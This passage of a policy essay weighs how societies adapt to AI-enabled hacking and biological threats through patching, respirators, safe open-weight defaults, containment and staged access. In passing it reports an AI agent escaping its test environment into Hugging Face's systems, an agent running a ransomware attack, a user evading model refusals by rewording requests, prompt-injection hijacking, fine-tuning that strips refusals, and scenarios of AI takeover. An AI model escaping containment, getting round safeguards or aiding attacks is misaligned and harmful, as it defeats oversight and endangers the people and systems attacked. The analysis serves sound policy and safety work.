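Attackers responded quickly to some disclosures, and even a careful organisation can remain exposed after installing a fix. Attackers had begun using an earlier GitLab flaw one day after it became public in September (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). In October, they used one of the new flaws against Alpine Linux, an operating system common in cloud computing (Arghire, 2026, *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*). Alpine's team rebuilt the server and found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because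 the underlying flaw was in the programming language Ruby (The Hacker News, 2026, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*).

The known damage was much smaller than the number of flaws might suggest. Lambert wrote on 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), that the disruption had so far affected mainly those who run large digital products. Specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator because the industry has always suffered large thefts. Weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. After October, Lambert mostly stood by this, but nervously.

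A software flaw does not do harm on its own. Lambert cites an exploit Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, which could steal files from Firefox users only if they visited a website the attacker had prepared. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The others may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones in time. Some may also have been used in attacks that the victims haven't noticed yet.

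Criminals have already used AI in other attacks. IAPS describes a lone attacker who reportedly used AI in early 2026 to break into nine Mexican government organisations and take hundreds of millions of citizens' records. According to Aspen Digital, the security company Sysdig reported in July that an AI agent had carried out a ransomware attack from start to finish, rewriting a failing exploit in 31 seconds.

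### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. If defenders must spend ten dollars to offset each extra dollar spent on attack, attackers have the advantage. Giving both sides better AI can shift the balance either way.

Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find and repair each one in time with probability d. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that attackers have at least one flaw they can use is

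P = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^10.

| Attackers find | Defenders find and repair | Chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% | 99.9% |

Equally good AI on both sides can therefore make software less safe at first and much safer later. Early access for defenders helps during the dangerous period, as the row with 50% and 90% shows. But the last row shows that excellent AI does little for defenders who can't repair the flaws they find. Changes to real programs also introduce new flaws, so developers would have to check new code before releasing it.

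Software gives defenders a great advantage because a finished patch costs almost nothing to copy. One programmer's patch can protect a billion phones overnight if they update automatically. Old infrastructure benefits much less. The computers that control a water plant may run for decades, their manufacturer may no longer provide patches, and installing one may require shutting the plant down. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of 150 industrial operators installed patches at least once a month.

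Protecting people from a new virus is harder still. A vaccine has to pass safety tests, and then factories have to make billions of doses and health workers have to give them to people willing to take them. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop. Better AI may speed up vaccine design, but clinical trials and delivery would still take much longer than a software update.

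### Biological defences

DNA screening may prevent an attacker from making a pathogen. If it fails, the outcome depends on how soon people notice the outbreak, how well they can block infection, and how long vaccines and treatments take.

Early detection is valuable because infections grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, noticing an outbreak three weeks sooner means catching it when it has 1/128 as many infections. Hospitals may miss a new disease that looks like flu. Laboratories can instead sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. This can reveal an unknown virus, but the signal is weak while few people are infected.

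Masks and air-cleaning equipment work against almost any airborne pathogen, so governments can buy them before knowing what the threat is. A reusable respirator with filters costs about $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion. In early 2020, the US stockpile held about 12 million disposable N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. US regulators did not advise hospitals to stop reusing disposable respirators until April 2021.

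Cleaner air reduces the amount of virus each person breathes in. A standard approximation is

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose),

where a dose of 1 is enough to infect about 63% of people. Suppose two hours in a room would infect 30% of those present. Filters or germicidal ultraviolet lamps that cut the dose to a sixth would lower this to about 6%. If everyone also wore a respirator that blocked 90% of what remained, it would fall to 0.6%.

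The table gives rough lead times and costs, based on the Covid pandemic where possible.

| Defence | Lead time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing at existing sewage sampling sites | Months | Up to thousands of dollars a sample |
| Respirators for essential workers | Months, if factories have spare capacity | About $30 each |
| Portable air filters | Weeks | Usually $100–$300 a room |
| New ventilation across a country's buildings | Years | Often thousands of dollars or more a building |
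| New vaccine | 11 months from genetic sequence to first authorisation of a fully tested Covid vaccine; the international target is 100 days | Over $10 billion for the US Covid programme |
| Treatment with an existing drug | 5 months to show that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives | A few dollars a patient |
| New antiviral pill | 23 months to US authorisation of Paxlovid | Hundreds of dollars a course |

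In hacking, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months. If dangerous biological skills spread as quickly, the adaptation buffer would be long enough to buy respirators and portable filters for the most important workplaces and to expand sequencing. It would be too short to refit a country's buildings or build vaccine factories from scratch.

Vaccine development can start only once somebody has identified the pathogen, but the factories, trial plans and contracts should be prepared during the buffer. Even a vaccine developed in 100 days would come too late unless other measures slowed the pathogen's spread. If infections doubled every three days, one infection could in principle become ten billion in 100 days, more than the world's population. If masks, clean air and other precautions slowed doubling to every ten days, one infection would become about 1,000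 in the same period.

### Objections

Critics of relying on adaptation can fairly call it too slow. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Glasswing's partners had almost five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and open-source maintainers were still far behind two months after the release. Masks, backup power and safer programming languages each work against many threats, so governments can start on them before a dangerous capability exists, without knowing exactly what is coming. Starting early in this way doesn't help with a flaw or pathogen that needs its own remedy.

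Cost is a weaker objection, at least for society as a whole. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. If a comparable pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring each year, the expected loss is $276 billion a year, and reducing it by a tenth would be worth up to $27.6 billion a year. But the people who fund or do the work often aren't the ones who benefit. A volunteer who repairs a program used by thousands of companies may earn nothing for it. IAPS recommends public rewards modelled on a German scheme that pays people for finding flaws and for fixing them. In July, the US government announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate fixes, but Aspen Digital says it is unclear how it will help organisations that can't afford to make repairs.

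*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for governments to fund AI systems that monitor power grids, hospitals and laboratories for attacks. Banks already use simpler systems to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. But defenders need to know that their AI is reliable, and giving it control of a power grid creates a new target for attackers.

The most serious objection is that resilience may not stop an AI system that nobody controls. Bernardi and colleagues do consider a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI. They suggest limits on automation in high-stakes work, human approval for important decisions, and ways to remove harmful systems from power. These measures depend on people still being able to tell when something is wrong and act on it.

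Control of an AI system can fail as early as testing. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a hacking test and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, Aspen Digital reports. Better ordinary security might have kept it out, but a system much more capable than its defenders could look for weaknesses they had never considered. Resilience can make such a system's attacks harder and give people more time to respond, but it can't replace a reliable way to control AI.

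### How resilience fares as AI gets cheaper

Resilience works best when models take little computing power to run but a lot to train. The leading developers can then give defenders early access, and public tests show which attacks will soon become common. Defenders also know which open-weight models attackers are likely to use and can test their own systems with those models.

If existing capabilities can be reproduced with little computing power, defenders still get a warning, but they face more attackers and more varied models. A government would have to keep fixing a hospital's network, because each new generation of these models may find flaws that the last one missed. The capacity to repair software and replace old equipment would then matter more than any single early-access programme.

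If even the most capable systems come to need little computing power to train, an attacker could get a new capability first, and defenders could lose the time they would have had to prepare. Defences already in place, such as indoor air cleaning, stored respirators, manual switches and software with fewer flaws, would still help. But defenders could no longer count on having better AI than attackers.

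## Making the safest models the best free ones

People will use free AI models anyway, so a careful developer could make the best one, and most users, products and derived models would then start from a safe model. This strategy is meant to change which models people other than attackers use, whereas clean air and repaired software protect people whichever model an attacker uses.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* comes close to stating this strategy. The American company, which released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, calls safe open models public goods. They let many people develop AI and work on its safety, and they let outsiders inspect and change the developer's choices. The company sells a service for customising models, so it benefits if people want to customise them.

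The strategy works fully only if four conditions hold:

- people choose models mainly by capability and price;
- making a model safe costs little performance;
- the safeguards survive when others modify the model;
- the developer can afford to stay ahead of other free models.

### What people download and build on

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama. In February 2026, 69% of new derived models were built on Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024.

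Qwen also led in later counts. In August, Hugging Face listed 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models, according to Constellation Research. The Qwen figure had passed 170,000 by the end of November, as 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reports. Alibaba claims over 300,000, according to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026).

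Download counts are only a rough guide to use, because automated systems may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a large model once and serve millions of people. But the shift also appears on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese models' share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

Lambert and Brand think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choose the best open model by default. The timing is consistent with this, since the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, about eight months before Chinese models took the lead in total downloads.

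However, the best model for most users is a small one, not the most capable one overall. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which run on ordinary hardware. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. A safe developer would therefore need a good model in every popular size.

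In a survey of 1,411 developers reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. Only 17% said performance wasn't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but these answers concern its drawbacks. The responses suggest a safe model could win some users without being the most capable, if it were cheap to run and easy to approve.

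Use is also concentrated enough for a few good defaults to matter. According to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, and most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Singapore built a language model for Southeast Asia on Qwen, according to 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). The developer of the most popular base model therefore influences many products released by others.

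### What safety costs in performance

Some safety features make a model more useful. A company wants an agent that doesn't delete its files or obey hostile instructions hidden in an email. Gray Swan found the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, easy to hijack with such instructions, so a safer rival would have an obvious selling point.

Refusals are more likely to drive users away. A safe model that often refuses legitimate work will lose users to a less restricted one. Those users include defenders such as Hugging Face, which switched to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company.

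Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data seems to do little harm to a model's general abilities, at least in biology. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on general tests as the company's o4-mini, which had no such reduction. But the two also did about equally well on biology tests once OpenAI had trained both to stop refusing, so the reduction had no obvious safety benefit. The stricter filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested is better evidence that a developer can remove specialised knowledge with little harm to other abilities, though only in small models.

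### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tested how dangerous the larger version could become (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept those copies private. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch.

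They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1.

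The extra training made little difference in hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either field. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

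This was a much more useful test than checking how often the published version refused. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers acknowledge that more data or a better harness might have made the model more dangerous. They did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

gpt-oss had mixed results as a test of the wider strategy. It was never clearly the best free model. *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes the larger version as close to the leading Chinese models. Several Chinese models have since overtaken it. In CAISI's overall assessment, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, while gpt-oss had been about level with o4-mini, which came out in April 2025. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are newer and stronger than GLM-5.2.

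Even so, developers adopted gpt-oss widely. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. The larger gpt-oss model reached roughly 17 to 20 times its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs. Its modest hardware requirements may be part of the reason. At four bits per parameter, it takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100, while GLM-5.2 needs five.

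### Safeguards meant to survive modification

The gpt-oss study also showed that refusals are weak protection. The researchers retrained the model to refuse almost no harmful requests, and it kept its general abilities. Thinking Machines did the same with its own models and concluded that nobody should treat refusals as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight release. GLM-5.3's safeguards often failed even without retraining.

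Researchers have proposed many ways to make safeguards harder to remove, but the results so far are discouraging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat such defences. *TamperBench* (2026), which compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, describes a lack of realistic and reproducible tests. Studies have used different attacks and measures, so a defence that looks strong in one study may have faced an easier test.

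Filtering training data has held up better. Stephen Casper, who worked with O'Brien on the filtering experiment, argues in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that open-weight models may be the most important place to apply safeguards research, and that some methods can already reduce the risks meaningfully. AISI finds that no current method offers a hard guarantee, but that several together can help.

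Safeguards can be useful even if some attackers defeat them. Most people who adapt a model want it for harmless tasks, such as answering customers or summarising medical notes. But retraining a model for these tasks can accidentally weaken its safety training, so the adapted model may be less safe than the original. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing its safety tests and training examples along with the weights, so that others could check and repair their versions.

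### The cost of staying ahead

A safe model that is the best free one in January may no longer be the best by April. Between June and November 2026, Chinese companies released the weights of at least four leading models. American developers had released few of the largest open models. 腾讯科技 reports that in five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original American open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while China's largest each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion.

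A frontier company could catch up with leading open models without paying for another training run, by regularly releasing the weights of a closed model only a few months old. Leading open models match the scores of closed ones two to five months later, according to 凤凰网. The main financial cost would be lost sales, because an equally good free model would compete with the company's own paid service. In one test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41.

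Developers can still earn money from open models by running them for customers or helping to adapt them, as 人民日报 points out. Nvidia also gains if popular free models run well on its chips. But *Open Questions On Open Weights* doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long term. DeepSeek raised its price for generated text 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August, according to Mozilla, so its earlier prices may have been too low to last. Governments or charities could fund open models instead. A Swiss public consortium has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and released it, though keeping such a model ahead of Chinese companies' models would cost far more.

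Staying ahead also creates a safety problem. To clearly beat GLM-5.3 at hacking, a developer would have had to release a model at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. The strategy is attractive only if a model can lead in ordinary work while staying weak at dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines hopes to do this in fields such as biology, but hacking skills are much harder to separate from ordinary programming skills.

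### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Safer defaults would mainly reduce accidents. Suppose companies run 10,000 products on open-weight models, and each year 1% of products using an ordinary model cause a serious accident, compared with 0.1% of those using a safe one. If the safe model's share rises from 10% to 60%, the expected number of accidents falls from 91 to 46 a year. These figures are invented, but they show that the safe model's developer can prevent accidents without winning every user.

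Default safeguards can also stop people who misuse AI on impulse, such as a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate but wouldn't go looking for another model.

Twenty criminal groups that choose their tools carefully would be unaffected, even if 99% of other users switched to the safe model. They could still pick the least restricted model that is good enough, or pay someone to remove a better model's safeguards.

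A safe release can also help defenders. OpenAI adapted gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that check text against a written policy, so a small company can use them to screen its AI system's inputs and outputs. Thinking Machines notes that the winning team in a US government competition customised a model to find and fix software flaws. Researchers learned much of what they know about the weakness of refusals by studying open weights. These tools and findings remain useful even after a stronger free model appears.

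### Whether each release raises the danger

The main objection to the strategy is that every strong free release also gives attackers a better model. Developers reply that comparable models already exist. Thinking Machines used this argument to justify releasing Inkling, after its own tests and those of four outside organisations found no material increase in risk over existing open-weight models. OpenAI made a similar argument for gpt-oss.

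If the tests are sound, that is a good defence of a single release, but it is less convincing for a long series of releases. If ten developers in turn each release a model three points better than the last, free models gain 30 points, although each developer can truthfully say that it added little. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say that developers should consider a model's total risk as well as what it adds to existing models.

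The reply also conflicts with the strategy itself, because a model that is clearly the best free one has no free equal, at least in the tasks where it leads. Thinking Machines could say that Inkling added little partly because Inkling was not at the frontier. The conflict would be sharp in scientific work, where open models are still far behind. 凤凰网 reports that on a test of scientific computing tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, while most other open models scored below 10%. An American company that released a model close to Astra's level couldn't claim that a similar model was already free.

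Releasing a strong model may cost other people money even if it causes no disaster. Lambert, who supports open models, wrote after the October disclosures that "fine" might be the wrong word for what is coming in software security. He expects the industry to have to make expensive changes to how it works with software. A developer that releases a free model with strong hacking skills should count those costs, even if a rival would have released a similar model a few months later.

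### If more developers can train their own models

This strategy is best suited to a world where running a capable model takes little computing power but training one still takes a lot. Only a few organisations could then produce the leading free models, and a careful one could influence thousands of products, although any hidden flaw in its model would spread to those products too.

If reproducing existing capabilities becomes cheap, a safe developer will have more rivals, and some will release models with no safeguards. A good, safe, free model might still reduce the number of careless developers, because many teams would adapt it instead of training their own. The American companies that built on Chinese models did this even though some had large budgets. But teams that want something the safe model won't do would still train a different one.

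If even frontier systems need little compute to train, a careful developer would have to find the new method early and release a safe system before others released less safe ones. That release could be the most dangerous one yet, and it would do nothing to stop a careless team from building an uncontrollable system. In that case, publishing safety tools and training methods that other developers can use would probably be better than giving away the strongest model.

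## Containment or managed diffusion

A free model, however safe, cannot keep a dangerous capability from people who want it. A government can try containment, keeping the capability from most people for as long as possible. Or it can try managed diffusion, which means accepting that the capability will spread and trying to influence who gets it first, how fast and under what conditions.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

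In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching argument for containment. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, and asks what governments could have done about it.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries, the obvious responses all fail. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have asked colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the idea. Governments couldn't have collected all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Harsh punishment would have deterred most people, but not what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered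 greatly for it.

Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation. If the answer could equally well lie in any of three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number of attackers (a reduction of 0.3 orders of magnitude) has only a 5–10% chance of changing the outcome.

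Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Since nobody can change everyone's motives, the general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance.

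The policing would have to be almost perfectly reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people today. If police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still get through. If one success were enough to end civilisation, police would have to stop more than 99.998% of the 8,000 to keep the chance of disaster below 10%.

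Bostrom describes what containment might require. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived, and officers would review anything suspicious and could send the police. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A global authority would also need the power to make every country take part, since one that refused would leave the others exposed.

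He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that such a system would be good on balance. It could protect despots from rebellion, and a bad world government might never fall. But he warns against waiting for proof, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning. One compromise would be to build the system and leave it mostly unused, though its existence alone would make oppression more likely. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and pointed to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

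The argument is valid if such a technology exists, but a dangerous AI model that needs little computing power isn't necessarily one. Someone who wants to release a pathogen also needs DNA, equipment and laboratory skill, which society can control without watching everybody. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else needs to own a machine for making it. His general remedy becomes relevant only if AI removes the need for these scarce things or does the damage directly.

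### The nonproliferation programme and Toner's objection

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose something much less drastic. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They want to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They propose three measures:

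- compute security, which means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers, with the help of features that report a chip's location;
- information security, which protects the weights of the most advanced models from theft;
- safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers refuse dangerous orders.

The programme is more plausible than a plan to contain a superpower. Terrorist groups have few experts and little money, so even imperfect barriers could stop many of them. If one person in a million wanted to use a dangerous capability for mass murder, and 10,000 randomly chosen people had access to it, there would be only a 1% chance that any of them would want to use it that way.

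Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between rival superpowers. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. This part of the strategy also depends on compute, because rivals might not know what to sabotage if a small team could train the most capable system in an ordinary office.

Toner objects that the compute needed for any fixed capability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb also kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year the controls would intrude on more people and work less well.

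AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work like an export cartel, whose members can withhold something nobody else can supply. Chip suppliers have that power only temporarily. The commentary also argues that even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is a good point about military power, but it is less convincing for terrorism, because a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is, like an old bomb, still dangerous after better ones exist.

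Toner makes exceptions for short delays and for AI that escapes human control. These exceptions cover much of what other advocates of nonproliferation want. When she questions them, many turn out to worry at least as much about AI taking over as about terrorists, and to want controls for only a year or two because they expect very fast progress. She thinks they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, and that this makes them seem to be demanding permanent surveillance.

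Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues because she reads them as wanting to deny access indefinitely. Whether a delay would be enough depends largely on whether society can adapt to the capability in question. If it can't, Toner's answer fails too, but her objection to nonproliferation would still hold, since the controls would weaken whether or not anyone had found a defence.

### Extraordinary powers or defensive technology

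In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worry more about what governments would do to keep such controls working. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be.

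Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls to escalate. Limits on chips don't stop people from downloading models, so a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight releases, then access to closed models, and perhaps the publication of research. New digital technologies would keep prompting demands for similar controls, whereas nuclear controls didn't need rebuilding every few years. They don't object to chip export controls, which they regard as a modest step, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time.

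Their alternative is resilience. They point out that fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws at a scale no person can match. Anyone can download fuzzers, yet they became mainly defensive tools. This is encouraging, but a fuzzer can't plan and carry out an attack on a company, whereas the best AI models can in tests.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government is bad at building resilience. Lawmakers must fund it and many agencies must cooperate, whereas the president can act alone to restrict an AI company. If lawmakers don't fund resilience, a flawed restriction may be the only protection available. They reply that relying on restrictions makes the eventual failure worse, because a single breakthrough in training with less computing power could make the restrictions ineffective while society was still unprepared.

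Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority, such as clean indoor air, secure software and open-source vaccines. He calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He rejects Bostrom's tags because the central authority may itself be the source of danger. Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but he thinks this can't solve the problem if attack permanently keeps its advantage.

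The objection Buterin takes most seriously is that superintelligence may arrive before the defences do. His first answer is legal liability, which would extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. If liability isn't enough, he would accept a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one to two years. Large industrial chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

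Such a cut would reduce available compute by a factor of 10 to 100. If the compute needed for a capability fell 10× a year during the pause, better methods would offset the cut in one to two years. At 3× a year, this would take about two to four years. Progress would probably slow if researchers had less compute. Buterin calls both measures temporary because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

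A sudden discovery would be harder for Buterin's strategy to handle. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that whoever first found a major advance, such as a much better algorithm, might use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else and then take over. Defences spread across society help against many attackers of similar strength, but they may not be enough against a single attacker who is far ahead.

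### How staged access worked in 2026

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models is the fullest example so far of managed diffusion. The company first gave access to organisations whose software many others depend on. It required the partners it added in June to meet security standards, and it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, and its roughly 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of that number.

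Wider release depended on Anthropic being able to prevent misuse. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had good enough safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* quotes the company as saying its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. When a Fable 5 user asked about certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passed the request to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had tested these safeguards internally and with outside attackers, and accepted that they would also divert some legitimate requests. Vetted defenders could use Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards removed. OpenAI had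 a similar system for its hacking models.

The company chose the first users, set the condition for release and judged when it had met it. The government overruled it three days later. Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt that officials imposed export controls after learning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, of a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). The order arguably had all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's features. It also suspended Mythos 5, which took a tool away from defenders as well as possible attackers.

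Neither the company nor the government had full control over when the restricted period ended. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's tests found to be nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after such a release, the developer has lost control of the model, and export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

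A restricted capability can also spread to people who don't have an equivalent model. R Street's *Model Panic* describes a case in which several AI agents working together reproduced what a restricted frontier model could do. Knowing who has access to one model is therefore not a reliable way to tell who has the capability.

Keeping Mythos Preview private achieved little after August, but staged access can continue with the next model because Mythos 5 was still well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits.

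### The argument over restricting Mythos

On 22 June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) told business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace old equipment and practise for break-ins.

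Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the agencies' statement to mean that they no longer thought anyone could keep such capabilities from criminals. The statement doesn't say so, and its advice would make sense even if governments could delay the spread by a year.

Uren's best evidence is the case of a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions and claimed to have permission. In over 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he was able to continue by rewording his requests. Uren concludes that a model can't tell crime from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent.

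The case shows that ordinary hacking didn't require a frontier model, but it provides little evidence about whether restricting a much stronger model is worthwhile. In June the best open-weight models were about as capable as closed models from February, before Mythos Preview existed. Uren's claim that the debate was moot was premature then, but it became much more reasonable about two months later.

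Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, took a middle position in April in the Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He estimated that open models would take 6 to 18 months to catch up and called this delay a "total blessing", but he also thought it untenable for the security of essential infrastructure to depend on one private company. He expected cost to limit misuse because he guessed that running a model like Mythos would take about 100 H100s, at a total of $10,000 a day.

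Both the delay and the hardware turned out smaller. GLM-5.3 arrived in under five months and needs only a handful of H100s.

Lambert later thought that a leak in April would have been "more or less fine". He accepted that attacks might have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends and not a sudden jump in risk. He treated the warnings as a prediction that events could test, and noted that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He reconsidered after the October disclosures. Critics had told him that safety researchers never predicted a true disaster, so he looked up what they had said. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had spoken of "an actual disaster" if criminals got the model, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert now considered more reasonable. He kept most of his view but gave more credit to those who had warned of a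 new era of instability.

### Whether the delay was worth its cost

The limited damage by late October could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that Glasswing's partners repaired the most important flaws in time. It doesn't settle the argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

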